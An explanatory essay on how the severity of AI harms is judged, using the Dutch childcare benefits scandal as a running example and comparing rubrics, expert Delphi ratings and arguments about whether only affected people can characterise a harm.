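# Judging how serious an AI harm is: who decides, and how affected people are asked

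## What a severity judgement is and why one is needed

A severity judgement is an estimate of how serious a harm would be if it happened. Organisations that build or use AI systems make these judgements when they assess what the systems could do to people, and regulators make them when they choose which problems to deal with first. The estimate is usually a level on a scale, such as "minor" or "critical", and helps produce a ranking that determines where money and staff go. An AI system can cause someone to lose a benefit payment, expose a medical history or send the police to the wrong address. People have to judge how serious these harms are relative to one another because no instrument measures this.

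### Harm, severity, likelihood and risk

Harm is actual or possible damage to a person, a group or something they value. Writers on AI define it differently. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, defines harms as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from deploying and operating a system. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a method for ranking AI harms, limits the term to negative effects that have already occurred and treats possible future ones as risks. The wider definition, which includes possible damage, is more useful for setting priorities because an organisation will want to rank damage it can still prevent.

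Affected people are those whom a system harms or could harm, whether or not they use it. For example, someone who applies for a benefit may never see the software that scores the application, and their children may go without things they need if the payment stops.

Severity is how serious a harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. Assessors commonly break it down into gravity (how bad the harm is for a person it affects), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (how far those people can be restored to their earlier position). Risk combines severity with likelihood.

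Suppose a benefits agency uses software that gives every claimant a fraud score, and that two things can go wrong for an honest claimant. Staff may hold up a payment while they check the file, which happens to 1 claimant in 20 each year and costs that person about €200 in overdraft fees and late rent. Or staff may wrongly demand €20,000 back, which happens to 1 claimant in 2,000. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the same expected loss per claimant:

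(1/20) × €200 = €10

(1/2,000) × €20,000 = €10

A single figure for risk therefore rates the two harms as equal, although many households can absorb the first and the second could make a family lose its home. Separate judgements of severity and likelihood are also easier to update. If the agency doubles its checks, both likelihoods roughly double, but a demand for €20,000 is just as bad for the person who gets it. The agency then only has to revise the likelihoods, whereas if it had asked its raters (the people, or models, that assign severity levels) for a combined score, it would have to ask them all again.

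Likelihood and scope can overlap. If each of 100,000 claimants has a 1 in 20 chance of a held-up payment, about 5,000 payments a year would be held up. An assessor may count this as likelihood or as scope, but counting it as both would inflate the result.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The example follows a real case. The Dutch tax office has paid parents a childcare allowance since 2005, and in 2013 it stepped up its search for fraud after a gang had used fake addresses to collect other benefits. The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes what followed. A self-learning risk-classification model used several dozen indicators to select suspect applications for staff to check by hand. One indicator was Dutch citizenship, and the Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality discriminatory.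 Investigators also targeted childcare providers they suspected, and the tax office stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents, sometimes before anyone had investigated them individually. When staff found an error, even a missing signature, they reclaimed the allowance for the entire year. Parents who asked which information was wrong often got no answer, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

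The affair became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. At that time around 10,000 families were known to be affected, according to Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021). By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the authorities had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), the members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about a court ruling published on 25 November 2026. In that ruling, a court in The Hague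 held the State liable for harm to one affected parent's children, who were also affected people even though they had never claimed an allowance.

Even the number of victims is in dispute. The newspaper NRC concluded from internal documents and seven sources that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not really victims, as NL Times reported in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Much depended on whether the tax office had warned these parents by letter before it stopped their payments. The state secretary for finance rejected the claim in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the postal records prove only that a standard letter was sent, and that the parent's own account always takes precedence in deciding who is a victim. She also declined to reassess the files,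 so the question will probably stay open.

It is hard to say how much of the damage to attribute to the software. The model selected files for a manual check, and the 2020 inquiry had no mandate to examine risk profiles. The ruin came from what officials, legislators and courts did after a file came under suspicion. This fits the view of Shelby and colleagues that such harms arise from the interaction of technical components and social power. That interaction matters when judging severity, because an assessor who had looked only at the model in 2013 would have seen people waiting somewhat longer for their money.

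The government of the day did expect this. Frans Weekers, then state secretary for finance, told parliament that the new measures could affect law-abiding citizens, for example through longer waits. He foresaw that innocent people would be caught up in the checks, but he underestimated how badly it would go for them. Senior officials also guessed at the likelihood, assuming that 80% of the parents in a suspect group were in the wrong and 20% in the right. The House of Representatives found no figures to support that ratio.

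Better information on severity was available quite early. In August 2013, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs called full repayment a very severe penalty for parents who had not known the rules. Between December 2013 and June 2014, the minister received several letters from and on behalf of victims describing the sums they had to repay. Parents were still required to make full repayment until October 2019.

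### Three harms to follow

The fraud-scoring agency in the running example can do three kinds of damage, all of which occurred in the Netherlands.

The most visible harm is a wrongful repayment demand. The Dutch allowance was largest for parents with the lowest incomes, so they generally faced the largest demands. Parents whom the tax office suspected of malice or gross negligence could not get a personal repayment plan and had to pay in 24 equal instalments, or about €833 a month for a debt of €20,000. Those who could not pay risked a forced sale of their car or home.

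The damage from months of delayed payment is less obvious, because the claimant eventually gets all the money. Until then, the household still has to cover rent and childcare, and a parent who cannot pay for childcare may have to stop working.

Being labelled a fraudster can harm people even if they lose no money. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the Dutch House of Representatives' report of a second and broader inquiry into fraud policy, found that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. It quotes a victim whom an appeals tribunal had vindicated: "I was ashamed of the situation I was in." Most people around the victim still did not know. Offices can also share a label. *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, reports that the Dutch tax office kept a blacklist of fraud signals, separate from the childcare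 model, and wrongly registered people on it as possible fraudsters, often with major repercussions for them.

The example is still relevant. Amnesty International (2026) lists risk profiling systems that authorities have deployed to investigate benefit fraud in Denmark and the Netherlands and to process residence permits in France.

### Why somebody has to judge

An agency has to rank these harms because, as Vei and colleagues point out, organisations cannot address every potential risk at once and have to set priorities. By the end of 2025, the Dutch compensation scheme had received 19,903 objections to its decisions and dealt with 11,200, so it gave priority to about 2,500 objections about whether the parent was a victim at all. The agency in the example might have the budget for one reform this year: faster checks, a second reviewer for every repayment demand, or a clean-up of old fraud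 markers. Whichever it picks, it has ranked the three harms, even if it never describes the choice as a judgement of severity.

Ranking would still be easy if the harms shared a unit. A repayment demand comes in euros and a delay in weeks, but a fraud label comes in neither, and most harms from AI systems resemble the label in this respect. Shelby and colleagues sort the harms in the literature into five types:

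- allocative harms, where a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly
- representational harms, where it demeans or stereotypes a group
- quality-of-service harms, where it works worse for some people than for others
- interpersonal harms, such as harassment that technology makes easier
- social system harms, which damage institutions or deepen inequality

Allocative harms are the most likely to come with a figure. Other harms, and distress in general, rarely involve anything that can be counted. A person under investigation for benefit fraud in Denmark told Amnesty International that it was like "sitting at the end of the gun". That fear can't be converted into weeks or euros, and it sets in whether or not the investigators ever find anything. Even a sum in euros can mislead a little, since a €2,000 loss that merely annoys one household can get another evicted.

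Institutions that need a number anyway have to make one up. In the Dutch scheme, the Ministerie van Financiën explains, recognised parents receive 25% of the amount by which the authorities disadvantaged them for material damage, plus €500 for non-material damage for every half-year their problems lasted, with a minimum total of €30,000. Eight years of trouble therefore bring €8,000 for distress, whether the parent was barely upset or lost a marriage over it. (Parents can claim additional damage by another route.) Officials can settle tens of thousands of cases with this rule because it measures how long the trouble lasted and leaves out how bad it was. About six in ten recognised parents received no more than the minimum, so people with very different histories got the same sum. No observable fact about the parents would show that the right rate was €500 rather than €300 or €900. The rate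 is a defensible convention, but the agency in the example can't use it to decide whether a fraud label is worse than three months without money.

Raters also disagree when they put numbers on harms directly. Vei and colleagues cite research in which curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because the reports were incomplete. They conclude that an ordinal scale, which ranks harms without measuring the distances between levels, is safer than precise scores. That seems right, because an ordinal scale removes the need to say how much worse one harm is than another, though someone still has to decide which is worse.

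### The steps of an assessment

A full assessment has six steps. The agency first chooses a scale, so that everyone who calls a harm "serious" means roughly the same thing. Then it chooses who judges: its own caseworkers, outside experts, a sample of the public, claimants, perhaps a language model. The third step is to find the affected groups, which is hard because the agency's files list claimants but not their children or the people who stopped claiming out of fear. Fourth, the agency asks these groups how serious the harms are, by questionnaire, interview or meeting. A planned procedure for getting people's judgements is called elicitation. Since the answers will differ, the fifth step is to combine them using an aggregation rule, which turns many judgements into one score or ranking. Finally, the agency decides which harm to act on and what to do about it.

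Early choices limit later ones. If the agency defines the levels of its scale in euros, the fraud label will rank lowest no matter who judges it. If only the agency's own caseworkers judge severity, it may never look for the affected groups. Later steps can also change earlier choices. Interviews with claimants may reveal a harm that nobody had listed, and the agency then needs to review its scale.

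Two questions arise at all six steps. The first is who should judge. Caseworkers know the files, and experts can compare one system with many others. But if harms are lived experiences, the person who has lived through one knows something about it that caseworkers and experts do not, and some would say that only this person can characterise it. The second question is how an agency can get the judgement it needs when the people it wants to hear from may be hard to find, may disagree with one another, and may have good reason not to answer its letters.

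## How severity scales are built and filled in

Anyone who builds a severity scale must decide what raters should look at, how many levels to offer and what each level means. These decisions limit which harms can receive the highest rating. The usual components of severity come from work on companies and human rights, and people who assess AI have turned them into levels in quite different ways.

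### Gravity, scope and remediability

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, describe what companies should do about the harm they cause to people's rights. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact*, a definition for companies that report on this work, names three characteristics that can make such harm severe: its gravity (which the text calls "scale"), its scope and its irremediability. Gravity here means how badly the harm damages a right, and irremediability means how hard it would be for people to enjoy that right again.

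The benefits agency in the running example could score its three harms as follows. The scores and the figure of 1,000 people for the fraud label are invented. The other two figures follow from the agency's 100,000 claimants and the probabilities of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20.

| Harm | Gravity | Scope | Difficulty of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful repayment demand | Very high: a family may lose its home | Low: about 50 people a year | High: a refund does not bring back the home |
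| Months of delayed payment | Medium: the household borrows and falls behind on rent | High: about 5,000 people a year | Low: the agency pays the arrears and can cover the fees |
| Fraud label | High: shame, and suspicion from other offices | Medium: about 1,000 people a year | Very high: nobody knows who has seen or copied it |

The repayment demand scores high for difficulty of remedy even though money is easy to return. The Dutch childcare benefits affair supports that score. It became public in 2018, and at the end of 2025 the compensation scheme still had about 8,700 objections to deal with. How hard a harm is to remedy also depends on the institution, so an agency with a hardship fund and a fast appeals desk could fairly give the same demand a lower score.

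The demand is the gravest harm, the delay reaches the most people, and the label is the hardest to undo. Under the UN definition, an impact is severe if it has "one or more" of these characteristics, so all three harms could qualify. This wording protects small groups, since a company can't dismiss the ruin of 50 families just because they are few. But it doesn't rank harms that qualify for different reasons, and the agency has money for only one reform.

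### Four levels for each right

The European Commission's research directorate has issued advice that uses similar components, for researchers seeking EU funding for projects involving AI. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for assessing how such a project could affect people's fundamental rights. Alessandro Mantelero, who teaches law at the Polytechnic University of Turin, prepared the note with support from Commission staff. According to its legal notice, it "does not constitute official EU guidance". It may still have some influence, because its checklist tells ethics reviewers to ask for an assessment where a proposal lacks one.

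Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that assessors rate each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. They base the level on how likely the harm is, how many people it could affect, how grave it is and how difficult it would be to repair. They do not assign numeric scores or average across rights. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, had already argued for ranked levels, and against using numbers or letting a low level for one right offset a high level for another.

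Rating each concern separately keeps one from dominating the rest. EU organisations already have to assess the risks of some kinds of data processing. In theory that assessment covers other rights too, but according to a passage of the note that Rijo quotes, assessors justify their decisions in data protection terms, which "largely obscures the rationale" where other rights are concerned. A benefits agency that worked this way would examine its fraud markers closely, because they are personal data, but might say little about a family that lost its home.

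The ban on numbers follows from the usual argument for ordinal scales, which is that raters can often agree on which harm is worse but not on how much worse. A score of 3.7 would suggest that somebody had measured the difference. It would also tempt readers to do arithmetic with the scores, which is harder with labels such as "high".

Averaging has a different fault, because it lets low scores for some rights offset a very high score for another. Suppose the agency's software barely affects property, social assistance and data protection but discriminates badly against people with a foreign background. If the agency coded the four levels from 1 to 4, it would record three 1s and a 4, an average of 1.75, which is below medium. But the safety of other people's property does not help someone who suffers discrimination. The average also falls as more unaffected rights are added, so an applicant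 could make almost any project look harmless by listing enough of them. The note's annex gives examples from 35 articles of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and one "very high" among 34 "lows" would average about 1.1.

The drawback of these rules is that they produce a profile of separate ratings rather than a ranking. This matters little to an ethics panel, which wants to know which rights need protection before a project goes ahead. But an agency that can fund only one reform would still have to compare a "very high" for one right with a "very high" for another.

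Mantelero's 2024 article also departs from the UN definition by counting the number of people under likelihood instead of severity. The 5,000 late payments would then not make a delay more severe, and it would rank well below the repayment demand and the fraud label. Under the UN definition, those 5,000 people could be enough to make the delay severe. Either convention works if raters apply it consistently, but an agency can't combine severity levels from both in one table.

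### From a list of harms to a rubric

Raters must largely decide for themselves what a word such as "high" means. A rubric leaves them less to interpret by attaching a description or a threshold to every level. The best-known rubric for AI incidents began as a list of harms without levels, drawn up at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

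Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, developed CSET's framework after annotators had spent a year working through about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database. They separate tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which usually nobody can observe directly. The tangible categories they suggest are physical harm, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The intangible ones are detrimental content, differential treatment, and violations of human or civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. In the Dutch childcare case, for example, they class the families' debts as tangible and the disproportionate accusations against immigrant families as intangible.

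In this framework, damage is an AI harm only if it is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour and would not have happened without that behaviour. Assessors apply this test before judging severity, and they could argue at length about whether all the damage in the Dutch case passes it.

CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms. One case involved a Scottish football club whose automatic camera kept mistaking an official's bald head for the ball and so missed the play. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others would say the fans or the official suffered real distress. Hoffmann and Frase left severity to future work and noted that research on measuring it, particularly for intangible harm, was continuing.

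Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, added the missing levels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a severity scale with quantifiable criteria for the ten categories CSET had suggested. The MIT AI Incident Tracker now uses a version of this scale. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the current rubric has 13 categories, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The three additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know and believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

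A language model fills in the scale. In the version Mylius describes, the model first reads the news reports about an incident, writes a summary and lists the harms by category. In a separate step, it receives only the structured list and gives each harm a severity level, with a short justification that people can check later. Mylius withheld the reports' commentary from this second step because he found that it led to misclassification. The separation probably makes ratings more consistent, but a victim's own account can influence the severity level only if the first step included it in the list.

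Spot checks suggested that the severity ratings of about 20% of incidents differed from a human reader's by one or two points. Two points separate "minor" from "severe" on this scale. Differences were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those with countable thresholds.

People do not apply the rubric very consistently either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 incidents in 10 harm categories, giving 100 ratings each. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31, which by convention counts as only "fair". Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Several language models came at least as close to the ratings the two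 reviewers settled on after discussion. Ten incidents is a very small sample, and kappa can be low when most ratings fall on one level, which may have happened here because most incidents cause no harm in most categories. Still, the result gives little reason to think that written thresholds remove the need for judgement.

The tracker also misses whole kinds of harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents, all from a database that relies on voluntary reports. Hoffmann and Frase noted that more than 99% of the reports in that database were in English in early 2023, and newsworthy cases were probably over-represented. Because the model rates one incident at a time, the scale does not capture harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. A late benefit payment that costs a family €200 will rarely make the news,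 and ten years of such payments at the example agency, affecting about 50,000 claims, might never appear as an incident.

Missing information can also lower a severity rating, because "negligible", the lowest level, includes incidents for which the reports mention no harm of that type. If a newspaper article about a wrongful repayment demand gave the amount but left out the parent's depression, the psychological harm would be rated negligible.

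### How 272 experts used a related rubric

The same scale can also be used to assess future harms. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a rubric with CSET's ten categories and Mylius's five levels to ask 272 experts about the next five years. They ran a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Participants came from 37 countries, though 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America.

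The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to cyberattacks. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked them "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk by 2030, assuming that organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. They divided 100 points among the five levels. If a risk could cause several types of harm, they had to use the type with the highest level.

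"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state or a global collapse of democracy. On average, experts put 21.5 of their 100 points on this level for dangerous capabilities, meaning AI systems with abilities such as deception, weapons design or cyber-offence that could lead to mass harm. The 95% confidence interval was 16.9 to 26.4 points. Harm in any one of the ten categories was enough to count as catastrophic, so the average is not a 21.5% chance of a million deaths. An expert who expected a $100 billion loss and no deaths would have put points on the same level.

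The researchers also calculated a mean severity for each risk, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. Dangerous capabilities scored 3.49. The following split of the 100 points would produce that mean; only the 21.5 comes from the study, and the other four figures are invented:

(6 × 1 + 14 × 2 + 26.5 × 3 + 32 × 4 + 21.5 × 5) / 100 = 3.49

Taking the mean treats the steps between levels as equal, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee. The points represent how likely each level is, so the mean combines likelihood with severity and is closer to a measure of risk than of severity alone. For example, a terrible harm that almost certainly will not happen gets a low mean.

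The order at the top is less clear than a ranking suggests. Competitive dynamics (a race between AI developers or states) and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks also scored 3.49, although experts put the likelihood of catastrophe at 16.6% for the first and 21.0% for the second. Concentration of power followed with 3.47 and false information with 3.44. False information is only 0.05 points behind dangerous capabilities, but its likelihood of catastrophic harm, at 12.8%, is little more than half as high. An agency would therefore treat these two risks as nearly equal if it ranked by mean score, but not if it ranked by the likelihood of catastrophic harm.

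The experts put the probability of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues caution that they recruited specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts do, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They describe the figures as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies. Estimates from forecasting tournaments for catastrophes by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%, but one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths, so much of the gap may come from the definition.

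Environmental harm shows how much the object of the rating matters. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page reported that only one incident in the tracker had scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. The Delphi experts gave environmental harm a 12% likelihood of catastrophe even if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce it. The two results do not contradict each other. Power stations and data centres do their damage gradually, so a rater of single incidents finds almost nothing, while an expert who imagines five years of growth can add it all up. (Only 34 participants claimed expertise in this risk, the smallest group in the study.)

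### The values built into a scale

All of these scales involve value judgements, as their makers mostly admit, starting with the choice of categories. When CSET adapted its framework for the AI Incident Database, it recorded only three groups of intangible harm and left out privacy and psychological harm for the time being. Hoffmann and Frase explain that the chosen groups occurred relatively often, were fairly easy to assess and were "of significant interest to the larger AI and policy community". These are sensible reasons for a research team with limited time, but they also mean that what policy specialists cared about in 2023 helped decide which harms were counted.

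The categories also determine who can be counted as a victim. The Delphi study included the welfare of AI systems among its risks, but the rubric had no column for harm to AI systems or animals. To rate AI welfare, experts were told to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which many found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the resulting low ratings out of their main charts and warned against taking them to mean that the issue is unimportant.

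A gap of this kind may explain an odd result in the study. All participants, whatever their expertise, also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance, where people trust or depend on AI systems too much, ranked 8th out of 24 on this question but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find some risks outside their own field especially striking, or may have concerns that the rubric does not fully capture. The second explanation seems plausible because overreliance can cause emotional dependence, weaker social ties and a loss of autonomy, and none of the ten columns fits these well. The incident tracker's newer categories of psychological and epistemic harm would fit them better.

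The two questions also went to different groups, and people can be "concerned" about a harm that is fairly mild but very likely. Because the study didn't repeat the severity question with a fuller rubric, it can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

The anchors, the descriptions and thresholds that define each level, involve a harder value judgement because they treat different harms as equally serious. Mylius avoided this problem by stating that a level in one category need not match the same level in another. The problem was unavoidable in the Delphi study, where experts had to express ten kinds of harm in a single rating. Saeri and colleagues concede that the anchors may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than with 1 million, and they think a separate Delphi study would be needed to agree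 on better anchors.

Dividing the rubric's dollar thresholds by its casualty thresholds gives an implied price for a life. At the catastrophic level, 1 million deaths correspond to $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. At the "substantial" level, 1 to 99 casualties correspond to $1 million to $100 million in losses, or about $1 million per casualty. A life is therefore worth roughly ten times as much at the lower level. The thresholds mark broad bands, and nobody on the team proposed these prices, but anyone who ranks risks with the rubric applies them.

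In an earlier draft, the financial threshold for "catastrophic" was $10 billion, which implied $10,000 per death. The researchers raised it after pilot tests with six experts, partly because estimates of current annual damage from some risks already exceeded $10 billion. But "severe" still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion had no level. The higher threshold also meant that fewer losses counted as catastrophic.

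The rule about using the highest level makes uneven anchors matter more. If one column sets the threshold for "catastrophic" too low, any risk with an effect in that column can get that rating, however strict the other columns are. The rule is useful because it stops a mild financial effect from lowering the rating of a massacre, much like the ethics note's ban on averaging across rights. But a single Delphi rating doesn't show which column determined it, whereas the ethics note keeps the levels separate so readers can see which right led to the high rating.

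Anchors also determine the range of harms that a scale can distinguish. The Delphi rubric has to cover harms up to the end of humanity, so almost everything a benefits agency could do falls near the bottom. "Systemic discrimination" is classed as "minor", as are severe restrictions on the rights of thousands of people. So is a breach of identifiable data that affects up to 1,000 individuals, which means the fraud label in the example would probably get a 2 out of 5. These anchors make sense for comparing discrimination with engineered pandemics, but an agency that used them to set its own priorities would give its worst mistakes low and nearly identical scores.

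Most of the rubric's columns implicitly set how gravity trades off against scope. For physical harm, the two lowest levels depend on how badly people are hurt, and the three highest on how many die. Privacy levels depend mainly on the number of people affected, and financial levels on the total sum. Remediability, the third UN component, appears explicitly only in the environmental column, which distinguishes reversible from irreversible damage.

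The benefits agency would rate a wrongful demand as worse than a delay if it rated single cases, but not if it rated a year's total. If the dollar thresholds are read as euros, a single delay that costs a claimant €200 is "negligible" and a single wrongful demand for €20,000 is "minor". Over a year, 5,000 such delays cost claimants €1 million, and 50 such demands also come to €1 million. Both totals lie exactly on the boundary between "minor" and "substantial", so the rubric does not distinguish between them.

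Someone who thinks losses should be added up will accept the tie, but someone who thinks nobody should lose a home so that thousands can avoid an overdraft fee will reject it and put the demand first. The number of claimants and the sums involved can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept them. The agency can record gravity and scope in separate columns and state in writing which takes precedence when they conflict, so that claimants can see the choice and object to it.

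## The argument that only those who experience a harm can characterise it

An agency torn between gravity and scope could ask its claimants which should take precedence. Some writers on AI would give claimants a larger role than that, and a few come close to saying that nobody else is in a position to judge. To characterise a harm, in this debate, is to say what it consists of and how serious it is. The argument for leaving this to the people who go through it has three premises and a conclusion:

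1. How severe a harm is depends on what it does to a person's life.
2. Only someone who lives through a harm can fully know what it does to a life.
3. People who have not lived through it misjudge it.
4. Therefore, only those who experience a harm can characterise it.

The fraud label in the running example makes this argument persuasive. A caseworker who sees the marker in a file could not learn from it about the shame that one Dutch victim described.

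Even so, the conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. Someone can lack full knowledge of a harm and still know enough to pick the right level out of four. The third premise is about outsiders' mistakes and doesn't rule out that insiders make mistakes too. Experience mostly helps people judge gravity and, to some extent, remediability. A parent who has to repay €20,000 can't tell from that whether 50 or 5,000 other parents got the same letter.

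### Three strengths of the claim

People who appeal to lived experience, the knowledge gained by going through something, can mean three different things. Suppose claimants who waited three months for their money rate the delay's gravity as "very high", while the agency's caseworkers rate it as "medium".

If affected people have sole authority, the agency records "very high" and disregards the caseworkers' opinion. If their testimony is indispensable, the agency must hear them before it settles on a level, but it may still choose "high" because of other things it knows. If their testimony is one kind of evidence among others, the agency weighs it against, say, figures on rent arrears, and could skip the interviews if the figures were good enough.

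Only sole authority matches the argument's conclusion. The other two claims are easier to defend, and writers often argue for one of them in language that suggests sole authority.

### Where the premises come from

The first premise is close to a definition, since Shelby and colleagues define harms as adverse lived experiences. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises a related argument about measurement. A company may check that its model's outcomes differ by no more than 10% between demographic groups, but that figure is only a proxy. It does not measure the distress of people whom the algorithm repeatedly misrecognises, or even the money they lose.

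The philosopher L. A. Paul supports the second premise in *Transformative Experience* (2014), where she argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way. Someone who has never tasted a durian doesn't know what it tastes like, and on her view someone who has never had a child doesn't know what having one will be like for them. Some of these experiences also change what a person cares about, so people can't work out the value of such an experience by imagining it beforehand. *That's Above My Paygrade* (Tilton, 2024) discusses more everyday examples from the philosopher Quill Kukla. For instance, disabled people know the limits of certain building designs from using the buildings, and Kukla holds that others can't acquire this knowledge just by being told.

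Paul's reasoning creates a problem for severity judgements, because organisations should make many of them before a system goes into use. At that point no claimant has lived through the harm, and claimants can imagine it no better than caseworkers can. Like everyone else, they would have to rely on testimony from people who went through something similar elsewhere. A harm may also change what people value, so that they rate it differently before and after. The argument gives the later rating priority without justification.

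The third premise draws mainly on standpoint theory, a family of views about how social position affects knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, its founders wanted enquiry to begin from women's lived experiences, particularly of caring work. Nancy Hartsock's Marxist version holds that material life "sets limits on the understanding of social relations" (quoted in Tilton) and that the view from the top is partial and distorted. Sandra Harding argued that what she called strong objectivity requires starting from marginalised lives. Her *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993) contrasts this with the weak objectivity that she thinks traditional science achieves. Donna Haraway, in a 1988 essay excerpted in Seeing Systems' *Situated Knowledges*, argued for "the view from a body" and against a view "from above, from nowhere".

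Standpoint theory does not give those who experience a harm sole authority to characterise it. Its central claim, according to Wylie and Sismondo's *Standpoint Theory*, is that some social positions have the potential to produce a privileged perspective. In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), Alison Wylie insists that this privilege is not automatic. She writes that all sides in a quarrelsome debate agree on this, and she doubts that any standpoint theorist ever believed otherwise.

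Wylie's main example of how the advantage arises is fictional. Blanche, a Black domestic worker in a crime novel by Barbara Neely, understands a murder better than the investigators do. Her white employers talk in front of her as if she weren't there, her friends in other households fill in the family's history, and she has had to learn to read her employers well. A claimant who has dealt with the benefits agency for ten years may have learned in the same way which letters its staff never answer. But this advantage comes from evidence and practice, and it has gaps. Wylie cites the philosopher Uma Narayan, who thinks oppressed people have privileged knowledge of everyday life under oppression but not necessarily of its causes. Workers in an export factory, for example, know how managers speed up the line but may not know why the owners moved the factory there.

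Tilton thinks some standpoint theorists are nevertheless committed to a stronger claim, that privileged people can never understand oppression they do not suffer. This follows if only marginalised people can reach the relevant standpoint and everyone without it faces deep limits on what they can know. She finds support for both premises in the literature. Patricia Hill Collins, for instance, describes Black women's angle of vision as "unavailable to others". Tilton rejects the first premise because the theorists themselves define a standpoint as a critical understanding that people reach through work, and outsiders can do that work.

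Tilton compares two white feminists. Susan Brownmiller's 1975 book on rape repeated the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists, which Gerda Lerner had criticised in 1972. Being white made Brownmiller's mistake more likely, but Lerner's example shows that it wasn't inevitable. Tilton also objects on political grounds, because telling people they cannot understand an injustice gives them an excuse not to try. The Dutch minister who received parents' letters had presumably never faced such a demand, but the letters still contained enough information to act on.

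Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, wrongs done to people as knowers, explains why outsiders might misjudge a harm even after hearing about it. Milano and Prunkl (2024), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, describe the two kinds she identifies. Testimonial injustice occurs when listeners discount what someone says because of prejudice, for example about ethnicity or gender. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people can't make sense of their own experience because their society lacks the concepts for it.

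Fricker's example of the second kind is Carmita Wood, who was sexually harassed before the term "sexual harassment" existed. She came to understand what had happened to her after speaking to Lin Farley, who worked at Cornell University. Farley and the students in her seminar had compared their experiences of unwanted advances, and these discussions eventually produced the term.

The case supports the third premise, since men in authority at the time would have been poor judges of the harm. It is also a problem for the argument as a whole. Wood had ample experience of the harm, but at first she could not characterise it either. She lacked a concept for it, which she later got from other people.

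### Who makes the claim about AI

Social media feeds are the clearest case in which the affected person alone decides what is harmful. In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) interviewed 12 people who find ordinary posts distressing. One, still grieving after a miscarriage, was devastated by a friend's pregnancy announcement. Another saw a picture of a centipede and threw their phone, breaking it. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh then built a browser extension that blurs, redraws or rewrites such content according to each user's own definition of harm.

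Overruling these users would be odd, even if a panel of experts found a pregnancy announcement harmless, because the filter changes only one person's feed and takes nothing from anyone else. The agency's choice is different because a euro spent on faster checks can't be spent on a second reviewer. Even Rashed and Jahanbakhsh leave clearly illegal content to the law and the platforms' rules, whatever an individual user thinks of it.

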